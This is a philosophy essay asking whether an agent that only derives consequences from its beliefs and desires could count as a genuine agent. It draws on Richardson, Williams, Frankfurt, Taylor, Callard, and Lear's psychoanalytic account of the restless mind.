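She can work out almost nothing about what to do from line 1. She considers taking Ruth to the concert, but it would finish too late and Ruth can't sit for two hours. She considers going alone, but the prospect seems rather flat. She realises that she has mostly enjoyed talking about the music after these concerts. So she settles on something more definite.

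```
1* I want an evening at home with Ruth, with a simple supper
   and a recording of the quartet.
```

Line 1\* doesn't follow from the other four. A night alone with a novel would also be a good evening, so someone could want a good evening without wanting this one. Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness, which lets us infer any plan that would be enough for our goal, would allow the step from line 1 to line 1\* if we added the premise that an evening like this would be a good one. But the woman didn't have that premise when she began. She was deliberating to find out whether it was true, and once she accepts it, there is hardly anything left to deduce.

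She also changed line 4 along the way, a premise that a deduction would have left as it was. She had wanted to go to the concert, and now she thinks she mainly wanted the conversation.

Her specification of "a good evening" is reasonable if it fits well with all her other ends, according to *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson's earlier dissertation. This answers the worry that she could have specified it in any way she liked. Sometimes the best fit means giving up an end altogether. In one of Garver's examples, someone wants to be a doctor, but the more he sees of medicine, the better law school looks. In another, someone who wants national security comes to desire courageous deeds for their own sake.

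These examples make it hard to believe that ends are beyond reasoning. An instrumentalist can still say that the woman already had a deeper end, such as enjoying herself, and found a means to it. But that end is at least as vague as having a good evening, so she would still have to specify it.

### What imagination can change

*Internal and external reasons* (Williams, 1981) defends a broad version of a view associated with the philosopher David Hume, that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably connected to her "subjective motivational set", which is everything that already moves her. Williams thinks this set changes as she deliberates, so the view supports the deductive agent less than it first appears to.

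Some changes in desire are easy to program. Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes a bottle of petrol contains gin. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, but he has no reason to, and he would lose that desire if he learned the truth. A deductive agent that had derived `want(drink(this))` from `gin(this)` could withdraw the desire when it deleted the belief.

Imagination is harder to explain as deduction. Williams says that someone who wants an outcome may come to picture it more concretely and stop wanting it. Suppose a woman plans to move to a remote village, then imagines a wet Tuesday there in February, with the shop shut and nobody to talk to, and no longer wants to go. She already believed that it rains there in February and that she would know nobody. Picturing the day may not have given her a new premise, but it changed how she felt about the premises she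 had. A deductive agent that already stores `rains(village, february)` gains nothing by deriving it again.

On Fehige's account of desire, roughly, something is dear to a person if fully representing it to herself would please her. The woman may therefore never have wanted to live in the village, and discovered this by imagining it. Her desires could then stay fixed while her knowledge of them improved. But this doesn't help the deductive agent much, because her desires would be facts about how she would respond rather than sentences from which she reasons, and she would have to do the imagining to discover them.

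Williams argues that deliberation can produce a new desire only from motives a person already has. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army, as all his male ancestors did, but he hates everything about military life. Even if a moving speech won him over, on Williams's view he wouldn't have reached the new desire by deliberating correctly, because he had no motive to deliberate from. Williams calls it "bluff" to say that Owen is irrational for refusing if nothing he cares about could lead him to the army.

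Williams agrees with the designer of a deductive agent that reasoning about what to do has to start from a person's existing motives, but he doesn't think those motives settle where she will end up. He calls practical reasoning "heuristic" and imaginative, and sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* gives this view a qualified defence and traces the indeterminacy partly to his claim that imagination, not rules, guides deliberation. Williams is more cautious about unconscious desires, because their connection to an action may be merely symbolic, in which case they may explain the action without giving the person a reason for it.

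### Desires about desires

We can also revise what we want by evaluating our own desires. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants to resist the craving. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

Frankfurt's test requires a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. The unwilling addict has one. Wanting to have a desire isn't enough. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but not want it to move him to take the drug.

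A hierarchy of desires alone is no obstacle to deduction, because a deductive agent can easily represent desires about its own desires. For example, we could store `want(not(moves(craving)))` and add a rule that lowers the priority of any desire the agent wants not to be moved by.

It also leaves a gap, which the philosopher Gary Watson pointed out in 1975. A second-order desire is still a desire, so it isn't clear why it should represent the addict's own view any more than his craving does. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire will need the support of a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series by identifying decisively with one of his desires, but a decisive wanton would still be hard to tell from a self-governing person. Watson thought that people usually begin by asking which course of action is worth pursuing, and only then form views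 about their desires. If he is right, the agent needs a standard of worth, which a hierarchy of desires doesn't provide.

### Judging desires by their worth

Taylor's theory of strong evaluation adds such a standard to Frankfurt's hierarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it isn't entirely clear whether either philosopher meant to replace the standard theory of action or to extend it.

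Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates Taylor's theory with a day at the beach. Someone who can't decide between vanilla and strawberry ice cream may choose vanilla because she feels like it. Taylor calls this weak evaluation. If she then sees a child drowning, she drops the ice cream because she thinks saving a life is more *worth* wanting, not just because her desire to help is stronger. This is strong evaluation, which sorts desires into higher and lower, or noble and base.

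The same second-order desire can come from either kind of evaluation. Suppose two men want to stop wanting revenge on a former colleague. One wants this because his grudge keeps him awake, so sleeping pills would solve his problem. The other wants it because he thinks the grudge is petty, which sleeping pills wouldn't change.

Taylor says that strong evaluations are "not rendered valid by our own desires, inclinations, or choices", which is why we can't deduce them from present desires. If the second man had derived "revenge is petty" from what he wants, it would stop being true when he wanted something else. But he takes it to be a standard that his wants can fail to meet. Meijer points out that someone who stopped liking vanilla could accept the change easily, but someone who stopped caring whether people drown would think that something had gone badly wrong with her.

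But this argument ignores the deductive agent's beliefs. We could store `petty(revenge)` as a belief and add a rule that deletes any desire the agent believes to be petty. Williams allows for something similar by including "dispositions of evaluation" among the things that already move a person. With this rule, the conclusion would follow from a belief about worth, which fits Taylor's own view that strong evaluations claim to be true.

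The harder question is how the man comes to believe that his grudge is petty. His colleague may have wronged him, in which case "petty" is the wrong word and "indignant" might be the right one. Taylor thinks that finding the right word for a feeling can change the feeling. If the man admits that he is envious, he may be unable to stay angry in the same way. His description and his desire change together, so he isn't applying a fixed rule to a fixed desire. A programmer could write `petty(revenge)` for the machine, but then she would have made that judgment herself.

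The philosopher Owen Flanagan doubted that strong evaluation marks out anything essential. He argued that normal people scratch when they itch and plan their holidays without asking what is noble, and that a snob who is convinced her clothes are superior would seem to count as a strong evaluator. Meijer replies that Taylor never meant to sort people into two types or to say that every choice involves questions of worth. This answers the objection about itches and holidays, and the example of the snob shows only that people can govern themselves by silly standards.

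Flanagan's doubt has some force against treating strong evaluation as a condition for agency in general. *Human agents as strong evaluators* defends the claim that people with no framework of strong evaluations would be in crisis. That may well be true of people, but someone still acts for a reason when she buys vanilla because she feels like it.

### Learning to value something

Strong evaluators already have some grasp of the values they apply. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people still trying to acquire a value. She defines aspiration as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new (quoted in Katsafanas 2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*).

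Her main example involves students in a music appreciation class, two of whom Katsafanas calls Brad and Jane. Brad only wants a good grade. Jane wants one too, but she also wants to love music for its own sake, and she would turn down any route to the grade that didn't help with this. She doesn't love music yet, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens for a bit longer. She can't say what she hopes to get from the class. As Hartman notes in a review titled *Aspiration*, a student who knew what was valuable about it would already value it.

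Callard concludes that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, which reflects both what appeals to her now, such as the grade, and the person she is trying to become. Callard argues that a present desire can explain why someone tries to satisfy it, but not why she tries to deepen it.

We can try to write Jane's reasoning as a deduction anyway.

```
want(value(I, music))
listen(I, symphonies) → value(I, music)
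So: do(listen(I, symphonies))
```

This does explain why Jane puts on a symphony, so aspiration doesn't make deduction useless. But the machine also needs a premise that defines success, and Jane can't supply one at the start because she can't yet say what valuing music consists in. Suppose we define success as listening without needing chocolate. A hypnotist could bring that about, and Jane would rightly think she had not got what she wanted. She can recognise success only as she learns to hear what is good in the music, and by then her idea of what she was looking for may have changed.

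A new value does not always appear at a single moment, as a conclusion does at the end of a proof. Thomason, in another review titled *Aspiration*, writes that people who become parents have often spent a long time imagining parenthood and watching other people's children. The decision to become a parent is only one point in that change.

Katsafanas thinks ordinary desires can explain all of this without a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he made himself do it because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. Running gradually became easier, he found unexpected pleasures in it, such as controlling his own fatigue, and he came to love running itself. At each stage his ordinary desires gave him enough reason to go on. Likewise, Jane respects people who love music, which gives her an intelligible reason to find out why they love it. He adds that nobody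 fully understands their own goals. A man arguing with a friend knows that he is arguing about who was at fault, but he may not know how much his jealousy contributes to the argument.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* similarly objects that Callard describes aspirants as having only intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. Most people who take up music do so partly because they have enjoyed some of it, which makes their progress less mysterious.

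Katsafanas seems right that existing desires can explain why people like Jane start and why they keep going. But his own case isn't one of deduction either, since his wish to be outdoors didn't imply that he would enjoy mastering his fatigue. He found that out by running. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, a dissertation by Elijah Millgram, treats attention to pleasure as a way to find out which things are desirable in themselves, and Katsafanas apparently learned from running in this way. A machine might also be able to revise its `desires` in response to experience. It would then be learning what to want rather than deriving it from what it wanted before.

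### Searching for better ends

A defender of machine agency could accept all this and treat changing one's ends as a search. Programmers would give the program a list of possible ends and a higher criterion for choosing among them, such as Richardson's idea of fit. In the case of the would-be doctor, the program might score each career by how well it fits his other ends.

| His other ends | Doctor | Lawyer |
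|---|---|---|
| Helping people | +3 | +1 |
| Being home at night | −3 | −1 |
| Winning arguments | 0 | +3 |
| Total | 0 | +3 |

The program deletes `want(be_doctor)` and stores `want(be_lawyer)`. It has changed an end by following a rule, and it can output the scores as its reason.

The natural objection is that this only moves the fixed ends up a level. The program no longer has to want to be a doctor, but it has to want whatever fits best with its other desires. Sometimes that is a bad standard. A woman's wish to care for her sick father may conflict with nearly everything else she wants, and she may still be right to keep it. We could let the program revise this standard, but it would need another standard to guide the revision. At some point it has to apply a standard that it didn't choose, just as Carroll's Achilles has to stop adding premises and draw the conclusion.

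Moving the fixed part up a level still makes a considerable difference. A program with the fixed end of reaching the airport will always have that end. Two copies of a program with the fixed criterion of best fit could learn different things and acquire quite different ends. Their designer would have foreseen neither, so it would be misleading to say that she chose those ends for them.

People also seem to start from standards they didn't choose. They get their first desires, and much of their sense of what is worthwhile, from biology and upbringing. If Williams is right, they can reason their way to a new motive only from motives they already have. On Velleman's view, they can't even disown the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If an unchosen starting point rules out self-government, then no person is self-governing.

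Richardson would reply that people don't have a highest criterion the way the program does. He rejects the view of the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick that our most general principles must also have the most authority, since some of our firmest judgements are about particular cases. The woman with the sick father can be more certain that she should look after him than she is of any theory about fit, and can reject the theory for that reason. She stops deliberating because she "declares closure", not because she has reached an ultimate principle. Richardson uses examples to argue that people can deliberate this way even about an ultimate end, one they value solely for its own sake.

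This is a better description of how people think than the table is, but it doesn't clearly exclude machines. A program could store its criteria alongside its judgements about particular cases and, when they conflict, give up whichever it holds less firmly. Its procedure would be fixed, at least at first. Presumably something in the woman's brain also determines how she responds to such conflicts, and she didn't choose that either.

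Perhaps people have one highest end that never changes, such as living well. In reply to Wiggins, Crifasi (1998) argues in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics* that such an end needn't be a universal rule, because a person would still have to judge how to realise it in her circumstances. A fixed highest end would then be no disadvantage, since it would leave almost everything open. But `want(live_well)` would do nothing in McCarthy's program until someone added premises about what living well involves. People don't start with those premises either, and they spend much of their lives working them out.

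A defender of the sufficiency claim could allow the machine to form its own ends too, by searching, learning from experience and revising its standards. None of the arguments about ends shows that a machine couldn't do this. But it would then govern itself largely through processes that aren't deduction. If the defender counts all of these processes as "deriving consequences", her claim is no longer about deductive agents, only that some kind of computation is enough for genuine agency.

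## Lear's argument that a mind is restless by nature

The man who gives up medicine for law is trying to get something right. People also change course in ways that spoil what they are doing. A student works for months and then oversleeps on the morning of the exam, or a man who loves his wife keeps picking quarrels with her. Davidson explained such behaviour as a local failure in a mostly rational mind. Lear thinks that minds are restless by nature and tend to disrupt their own workings. If he is right, a theory of mind limited to beliefs, desires and inferences leaves out something basic.

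### Davidson's divided mind

Davidson holds that rationality is part of having beliefs at all. As Cavell (1998) explains in *Beside One's Self*, anyone who has the concept of belief must know that it makes sense to ask what evidence she has for her beliefs, and must accept, at least implicitly, that she should hold the beliefs with the best support. If a woman regularly claimed to believe things while admitting that all the evidence was against them, we would begin to doubt that she had the concept. Davidson thinks a similar principle, which he calls the principle of continence, helps to define intention. It requires a person to do what she judges best, all things considered. A woman who intends to go to Mexico, rather than merely wishing she could, has presumably considered how long the journey takes and what else she would like to do.

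If rationality is part of what a mind is, irrationality is hard to explain. One of Freud's patients, known as the Rat Man, acted on the belief that his father was watching his midnight escapades, although he knew that his father was dead. We can't explain this by saying that he lacked one of the two beliefs, because he had to have both to be irrational rather than just mistaken.

Beliefs like these would be disastrous for a deductive agent, because in standard logic a contradiction implies everything.

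```
1  dead(father)
2  not dead(father)
3  dead(father) or at(car, moon)      from 1
4  at(car, moon)                      from 2 and 3
```

The Rat Man did not draw this conclusion, and Davidson's explanation of irrationality suggests how a machine could also avoid it. Davidson holds that a mind can have several semi-independent parts, and that the beliefs and desires within each part combine to cause actions as they do in a whole person. If lines 1 and 2 belong to different parts, neither part can derive line 4.

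Davidson thinks a desire in one part of the mind can also cause a change in another part without being a reason for it. In his analogy, a woman who wants her neighbour to come into her garden grows a beautiful flower there, and the neighbour comes in to look at it. Her desire caused the visit, but it wasn't the neighbour's reason for coming.

Davidson's example comes from Freud's case history of the Rat Man. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge because it might hurt someone. On his way home he thinks the branch may be sticking out dangerously, so he goes back and returns it to the path. According to Davidson, the man had a reason for each action, but he was irrational because, in going back, he ignored his own principle of doing what he thought best, all things considered. Perhaps he had a strong unconscious wish to put the branch back. That wish gave him a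 reason to move the branch but no reason to ignore the principle, so it must have caused him to ignore the principle without being a reason for doing so.

Cavell asks how this is supposed to work. The wish might create a separate part of the mind or push the principle into a part that already exists. Much else would have to go with the principle, since the man must also ignore the evidence against what he is doing and probably many memories connected with the conflict.

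An engineer could build a divided mind of this kind fairly easily by giving a robot two stores of premises, each with its own theorem prover, and letting one prover sometimes block the other's instructions. The robot might then throw branches into hedges and take them out again. So if Davidson is right about irrationality, irrationality doesn't threaten the sufficiency claim much, because a divided mind would be like two deductive agents sharing one body.

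### A leap without a reason

Lear objects to the idea of a second reasoner. In his 2005 book on Freud, which *Jonathan Lear On Freud's Unconscious* (2014) discusses, he considers another of the Rat Man's actions. The patient, whom Lear calls Mr R, removes a stone from a road because his lady friend's carriage will pass that way, and later feels compelled to put it back. Lear thinks we misunderstand the unconscious, at least in its deepest forms, if we say that love made Mr R remove the stone, that unconscious anger made him put it back, and that he had a consistent set of reasons each time.

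The branch in the park helps to explain why. If the man thought the branch was sticking out of the hedge, he had a reason to go back and push it further in, but no obvious reason to put it on the path, where he had just tripped over it. Davidson finds the irrationality in how the two actions fit together, but the second action is strange on its own. It looks reasonable only if we suppose a hidden part of the man wanted the branch on the path, and we suppose this mainly because we have assumed he must have had a reason.

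Lear's main example is Mr R's habit of leaping up from Freud's couch in moments of great anxiety, afraid that Freud was about to hit him as his father used to. Lear suspects that the beatings left Mr R unable to tolerate anxiety long enough for it to develop into ordinary fear. An adult who is afraid of a man can usually ask herself whether he looks angry and whether he has ever hit anyone. Mr R leaps up before he can ask such questions, and doing so cuts short the feeling he would have to examine. Lear says that Mr R's attitude to Freud "does not have sufficient structure to count as a reason", although a reason might have developed from it.

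We could still write down a reason for him.

```
danger(freud)
want(safe(I))
danger(x), want(safe(I)) → do(leap_away(x))
```

If Mr R believed that Freud was dangerous, we would expect him to leap, but we would also expect him to cancel his next appointment or bring someone with him. Instead, he kept coming back. If a belief is a state that can combine with many others, as a premise can, then whatever made him leap probably wasn't a belief. The leap wasn't a mere reflex either. When a doctor taps your knee, your leg kicks whatever you think of her, whereas Mr R leapt because of what Freud had come to mean to him.

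Cavell describes an even clearer case. Irene, a 23-year-old patient of the French psychologist Pierre Janet, had nursed her mother through her last illness and hardly slept for sixty nights. Afterwards she couldn't remember the death, and she told Janet that she agreed her mother was dead only to stop people from bothering her. But when she looked at an empty bed, she would spend hours holding a glass of water to the lips of someone who wasn't there and begging her to drink. Irene had kept some record of what had happened, but she couldn't state it or reason from it. Cavell suggests that something similar may be true of the man in the park. He may have been too anxious to ever judge what was best, all things considered, so he may have had no such judgement to ignore. Cavell still thinks Davidson's model suits cases where someone represses a fully formed thought.

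*Jonathan Lear On Freud's Unconscious* objects that a learned response would explain Mr R's leap just as well. A child whose father beats him learns to cringe and run, and the habit lasts. The paper also argues that Lear reintroduces the second mind when he says the outburst has "strategic value" for Mr R, because a strategy seems to require someone who devises it.

Lear has an answer to the point about strategy. A hedgehog benefits from rolling into a ball, though nothing in the hedgehog planned it. If leaping up spares Mr R a feeling he can't bear, the relief could keep the habit going without anyone intending it to. But this answer strengthens the other objection, because psychologists explain many habits this way without any theory of the unconscious. Lear can still say that this habit has a content, because we can't explain why Mr R leaps away from Freud without mentioning that he reacts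 to a polite doctor as he would to a violent father. That seems right, but it shows only that people sometimes do meaningful things without having a reason, not that every mind does.

### Phantasy and the pressure of life

In psychoanalysis, phantasy is unconscious imaginative activity that shapes feeling and conduct without being a belief or a reason. Many psychoanalysts spell it with "ph" to distinguish it from conscious daydreaming, though Lear often uses the ordinary spelling. The philosopher Sebastian Gardner also rejects the idea that the unconscious is a second mind, and treats it as a source of irrational desires that are expressed in phantasy.

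In Freud's simplest example, a baby responds to growing hunger by first hallucinating the absent breast. It imagines relief instead of working out how to get fed, and for a moment the imagining takes the place of the milk. In *Happiness*, Lear (1999) generalizes from this example, arguing that people experience life as pressure and that fantasies of "release from the pressure of life" lie at the heart of the human mind. Any way of living will therefore tend to produce a fantasy of getting outside it. For this reason, he thinks we can't understand the unconscious just by adding unconscious items to the usual psychology of belief and desire.

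Lear finds an example in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which opens with what looks like a logical mistake.

```
For every action, there is some good that it aims at.
So there is some good that every action aims at.
```

The conclusion doesn't follow, any more than "everyone has a mother" implies that we all have the same one. Other interpreters have tried to repair the argument, but Lear thinks Aristotle was introducing a new idea, that a whole life might have a single point, rather than inferring it. On Lear's reading, people who take up this idea begin to live differently.

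Aristotle calls the single good happiness and says it is complete and self-sufficient, but his listeners can't yet tell what would fit that description. For most of the book, a decent citizen can think he is already happy. Near the end he learns that his life is happy only in a secondary way, and that the happiest life is one of contemplation. Aristotle's listeners accepted the word "happiness" before he had filled in its meaning, so he only seems to be deriving the consequences of what they accepted at the start. The citizen now longs for something he didn't miss before. Lear thinks that if the citizen could simply reach a state of contemplation and stay in it, he would start to imagine a better happiness beyond it.

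A deductive agent would go wrong, by its own standards, if it made Aristotle's opening move. It also couldn't infer "I am not completely happy" from "happiness is complete" without being given a definition. But we don't need phantasy to explain the citizen's discontent. He may have heard an argument for contemplation that seemed good to him and believed its conclusion. Lear anticipates part of this reply. He says that even an achievable goal can be a fantasy, depending on which motives it organises and expresses. This may be so, but it makes the claim difficult to test. Carel (2001), reviewing *Happiness, Death, and the Remainder of Life*, the book that grew out of the lecture, also objects that Aristotle's happiness isn't only a distant ideal, since he makes flourishing part of everyday practice.

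### The argument in steps

In *Open minded*, Lear (1998) argues that philosophers have made the mind look more rational than it is, even when trying to explain irrationality. An argument against the deductive agent would need the ideas named in the title of the book's fifth chapter, *Restlessness, Phantasy, and the Concept of Mind*. The argument below is a reconstruction from Lear's wider work. The wording isn't his, and steps 5 to 7 apply his view to machines.

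1. People regularly disrupt their own thinking and plans, as Mr R does when he leaps from the couch.
2. Some of these disruptions have no reason behind them, conscious or unconscious.
3. They still have a meaning for the person, so they aren't just breakdowns in the machinery.
4. They come from phantasy, which is at work even when nothing goes wrong and is part of what makes something a mind.
5. A deductive agent's states change only when it receives information, derives something or acts on what it has derived.
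6. So a deductive agent has no phantasy.
7. So being a deductive agent isn't enough for having a mind, or for any agency or understanding that requires one.

Cases like Irene's support the first three steps, and step 5 is close to a definition. Step 4 is the hardest to defend, because it treats the process that makes Mr R leap as the normal condition of a mind. There is some support for it. Lear thinks a mind's tendency to disrupt itself opens up new possibilities, and a slip can sometimes do this. A woman who calls her boss "Dad" in the middle of a complaint may suddenly realize what she has been complaining about for years. But even if everyone has phantasies, step 4 also requires that nothing could be a mind without them.

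A defender of the sufficiency claim could also accept the argument up to step 6 but no further. She might say that the woman at the light switch acts for a reason whatever her phantasies are, and that a machine without phantasies could also act for a reason. The argument counts against her view only if she agrees that genuine agency requires a mind in Lear's sense.

### Bruner and Castoriadis on making meaning

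The psychologist Jerome Bruner reached a similar view without relying on psychoanalysis. He had helped to start the "cognitive revolution" of the 1950s, which brought the study of thinking back into psychology, but in *Acts of Meaning* (1990) he complained that psychologists had come to study how minds process information instead of how people make meaning. He thought that people make meaning largely by telling stories, especially when something isn't as it should be. In an experiment he describes, Joan Lucariello told young children about a birthday party. In some versions the party was normal, and in others the birthday girl was unhappy or poured water on the candles instead of blowing them out. When Lucariello asked about the story, the children gave about ten times as many elaborations for the odd versions. One child suggested that the girl didn't have the right dress to wear. Nothing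 in the story implied this, so a system that added only what its premises imply would not have produced it. But a language model easily could, so the children's invention doesn't distinguish minds from computers in general.

Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek-French philosopher and practising psychoanalyst, made a stronger claim in *The Imaginary Institution of Society* (1975). He held that every human psyche has a "radical imagination", a continual flow of images, feelings and wishes that it creates rather than merely assembles from what it has perceived. Logic works on definite, separate items, like the members of a set. Castoriadis thought this flow doesn't consist of such items, so nobody could deduce its next stage from its last. He allowed that people always create under constraints and with materials they already have. This makes his view more believable, but also makes creation harder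 to distinguish from a very complicated rearrangement of those materials. Being unable to predict one's next thought doesn't show that nothing determined it.

### Thinking without a task

If minds are restless, people should keep thinking when nothing requires them to. In 2010 the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert published a study of 2,250 adults who were prompted by phone at random moments to report what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else. They were thinking about something else in 46.9% of the samples, and in at least 30% for every activity except making love. People's minds wandered to pleasant subjects more often than to unpleasant ones, but on average people were less happy when their minds were wandering.

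Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 2014 that people also find it hard to keep their thoughts in order when they have nothing else to do. In 11 studies, they asked people to spend 6 to 15 minutes alone with their thoughts. In the early studies, 89% said their minds wandered at least moderately. In the best-known study, 42 people felt an electric shock and said they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the same shock. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women pressed it at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

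The neurologist Marcus Raichle found a similar pattern in the brain. In 2001 he and his colleagues described a "default mode", in which certain regions are more active when people lie at rest than during many kinds of task. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and Raichle estimated that concentrating on a task usually raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%.

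Later work has complicated all three findings. Paul Seli and colleagues argued in 2018 that a yes-or-no question about mind-wandering produces misleading figures. When they offered a range of answers, their estimates of mind-wandering ran from about 10% to about 60%, depending on how they interpreted the answers. Kieran Fox and colleagues pointed out that Wilson's participants had mostly rated the experience near the middle of the scale, so it is an exaggeration to say that people can't bear to think. In 2007, Justin Vincent and colleagues found organised resting activity in the brains of anaesthetised monkeys. The monkeys presumably weren't daydreaming, so a resting brain can be active without thinking.

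People do think a great deal when they don't have to, but this is only weak support for Lear's conclusion. Someone whose mind wanders in the shower may be planning dinner, and in a 2011 experiment by Benjamin Baird and colleagues, wandering thoughts were more often about the future than about the past. A program could also use its spare time to plan. Endless activity isn't a sign of a mind either, because any set of premises has infinitely many consequences, and Dennett's R1D1 could go on proving things about its wheels forever. To support Lear's conclusion, people's idle thoughts would have to go beyond what their beliefs and concerns imply, and we can't find out whether they do by counting them. The same would be true of an AI agent that kept producing text when nobody had given it a task.

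### Psychoanalysis as evidence

The more direct evidence comes from patients, and many philosophers don't trust it. In *Jonathan Lear, Love and its place in nature and Open minded*, Millgram (2001) says that most analytic philosophers regard Freud as the icon of a discredited orthodoxy, but he thinks Lear's reading of Freud isn't very orthodox and deserves more attention than it has received.

One of the main worries is suggestion, since a patient who spends months with an analyst may start to produce the memories and feelings the analyst expects. Freud replied that an interpretation helps a patient overcome his problems only if it matches something real in him, so successful treatment is evidence for the interpretation. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum answered that patients also recover with no treatment, or with treatments based on different theories.

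Branch (2000), in *Open Minded*, a hostile review of Lear's book, uses the case of Little Hans, a boy who was afraid of going into the street and of horses biting him. Hans said he was afraid because he had seen a horse fall in a frightening accident. We would normally accept such an explanation. Freud and the boy's father preferred one that involved his feelings about his parents, and Branch asks what entitled them to overrule Hans.

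Branch also reports Lear's general defence that psychoanalysts only extend how we all interpret one another, in terms of beliefs, desires, hopes and fears. Nobody gives up that practice because it falls short of experimental physics. But this defence fits badly with Lear's 1999 lecture, where he calls it complacent to treat psychoanalysis as one more science that extends the psychology of belief and desire. Perhaps he means that psychoanalysts use familiar methods to discover something unfamiliar. Even so, the more their discoveries depart from ordinary belief and desire, the less our ordinary success in understanding each other supports them.

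Some of Lear's examples are more doubtful than others. If a man whose father used to beat him now cringes when an older man seems to threaten him, we can see a connection without accepting much of Freud's theory. This explanation is about as secure as many everyday ones. The claim that hungry babies hallucinate a breast is far less secure, since nobody can ask them. But Lear's view that fantasies of release are at the heart of the mind depends more on that claim than on the example of the cringing man.

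### Whether every mind is restless

Psychoanalysts have only treated humans, and in *Happiness* Lear speaks of "human-mindedness", but an argument about machines has to apply to minds of any kind. Davidson gave such an argument for rationality. If a being's beliefs bore no sensible relation to each other or to the evidence, we couldn't say what it believed, whether it was a human or a Martian. Lear needs a comparable reason to think that we couldn't credit a being with a mind unless that mind disrupted itself.

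It isn't obvious what that reason would be. Suppose a woman has practised meditation for so long that her mind never wanders and no slip ever interrupts her. If we ask her the way to the station, she understands the question and tells us. We may find her a little uncanny, but we wouldn't say she no longer has a mind. Lear could reply that she has a restless mind under unusually good control. But even if we imagine that the restlessness has gone for good, she could still give directions.

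Aristotle's gods are a more extreme example. They need nothing and make no plans, and they contemplate forever without getting tired or bored. Aristotle thinks they are as happy as any being could be. Lear replies that contemplation is the most deathlike form of life, because if being dead were something we did, it would be like this, endless and driven by no need. But this suggests only that such a being wouldn't be *alive* as we are. It could still be thinking. Lear ties phantasy to the pressure of living, much as enactive theorists tie sense-making to staying alive, so a being without needs would have no pressure to imagine being released from. His claim may therefore be true of every living mind without bearing on whether there could be a mind that isn't alive.

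It is easier to defend the weaker claim that restlessness matters for self-government but not for every kind of agency. An agent that governs itself has to be able to question the standards from which it reasons, and it is hard to do this by deriving more consequences from them. People often start questioning their standards because something they did surprised them, as Velleman's man discovered his resentment only after it had ended a friendship. Davidson made room for this. Cavell notes that he regarded self-criticism as another case in which one mental state causes another without being a reason for it, since, judged by the desire that changes, there is no reason for the change. Even so, an agent might be able to question its standards without being restless.

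### Adding a disturbance

If a deductive agent lacks only self-disruption, a programmer can supply that with two lines at the end of the BDI cycle.

```
with probability 1/1000:
    delete one intention, chosen at random
```

Over 1,000 cycles, the robot has about a 63% chance of dropping at least one intention for no reason. Now and then it will set out for the airport and stop at the gate. Lear argues that Freud was wrong to explain the mind's disruptions by a drive towards death, and Carel quotes his claim that they "are not for anything". The robot's lapses have no purpose either, but nobody would say that they give it phantasies.

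The robot's lapses probably mean nothing to it, whereas Mr R's leap expresses his fear of his father. But if that is the difference, disruptions are not just breaks in a pattern. Carel suggests that repetition may point to a unifying principle, and Mr R does much the same thing each time. Lear's earlier work did give unconscious motivation an aim. Phillips, in *Reasons for Living*, quotes him as saying that it is "striving to be understood", but doubts this because Freud thought that unconscious wishes strive only for satisfaction. A random number generator can imitate disruptions that have no aim, while disruptions that do have one are more like the goals that machines can already have.

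We can also make the disturbance depend on the robot's history. Suppose a slamming door once damaged its arm, and now, whenever its sensors detect a door starting to close, it backs away before it has finished updating its beliefs. It never stores the fact that most doors close gently, so it keeps backing away for years. This has much the same structure as Mr R's problem, including the way the response prevents the learning that would end it. The routine isn't a deduction, so the robot is no longer purely a deductive agent, but it is still a simple program.

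Most of us would hesitate to call this a phantasy, probably because doors don't frighten the robot. In that case, as with McCarthy's program, nothing matters to the robot, and adding disruptions to its behaviour doesn't help.

It is also not enough to say that disruptions open up new possibilities, because random steps can do that with no reason behind them. Engineers have used random steps for this purpose for decades. A program that looks for the highest point in a landscape by always moving uphill will stop at the top of the first small hill it climbs. If it sometimes takes a random step down, it may cross the valley and find a mountain.

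### Could making meaning be a computable drive?

Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein, in *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making*, agree with Lear that people make sense of things far beyond what their practical goals require. Historians argue about the Bolshevik revolution, and strangers listen to gossip at the next table. But they think that this behaviour comes from a drive, like hunger, and that we can describe how it works in computational terms. (Enactive theorists mean something different by "sense-making".)

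On their account, the drive exists because we would learn too little without it. It is usually impossible to calculate what a piece of knowledge will be worth, since the number of possible futures in which it might be useful grows exponentially as we look further ahead. The brain avoids that calculation by rewarding us for understanding something now, just as a government pays for basic research without knowing which projects will turn out to be useful.

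The brain needs some way to measure understanding in order to reward it, and they suggest it may measure how far we have compressed what we know. Their example is the string GNIKAMESNES. A person who sees it as a jumble has to remember eleven letters. Once she notices that it is "sensemaking" backwards, she has to remember only a familiar word and the instruction to reverse it. If each letter, word or instruction counts as one unit, she has gone from eleven units to two and gained nine "units of sense".

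A programmer could build a simple version of this drive by rewarding a program for each unit it saves. The program wouldn't stay in a dark room, where everything is predictable but nothing is left to discover, or spend long watching static, which has no pattern to find. It couldn't measure sense perfectly, because mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every string. But it could use an approximation, as file-compression software does, and presumably brains have to approximate too.

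Such a program would do more than derive consequences. Once someone suggests reading GNIKAMESNES backwards, it's easy to check that this works, but the idea of trying it doesn't follow from the letters. So if Wojtowicz and colleagues are right, Lear can be right that minds do more than deduce, and a computer could still do what minds do beyond deduction.

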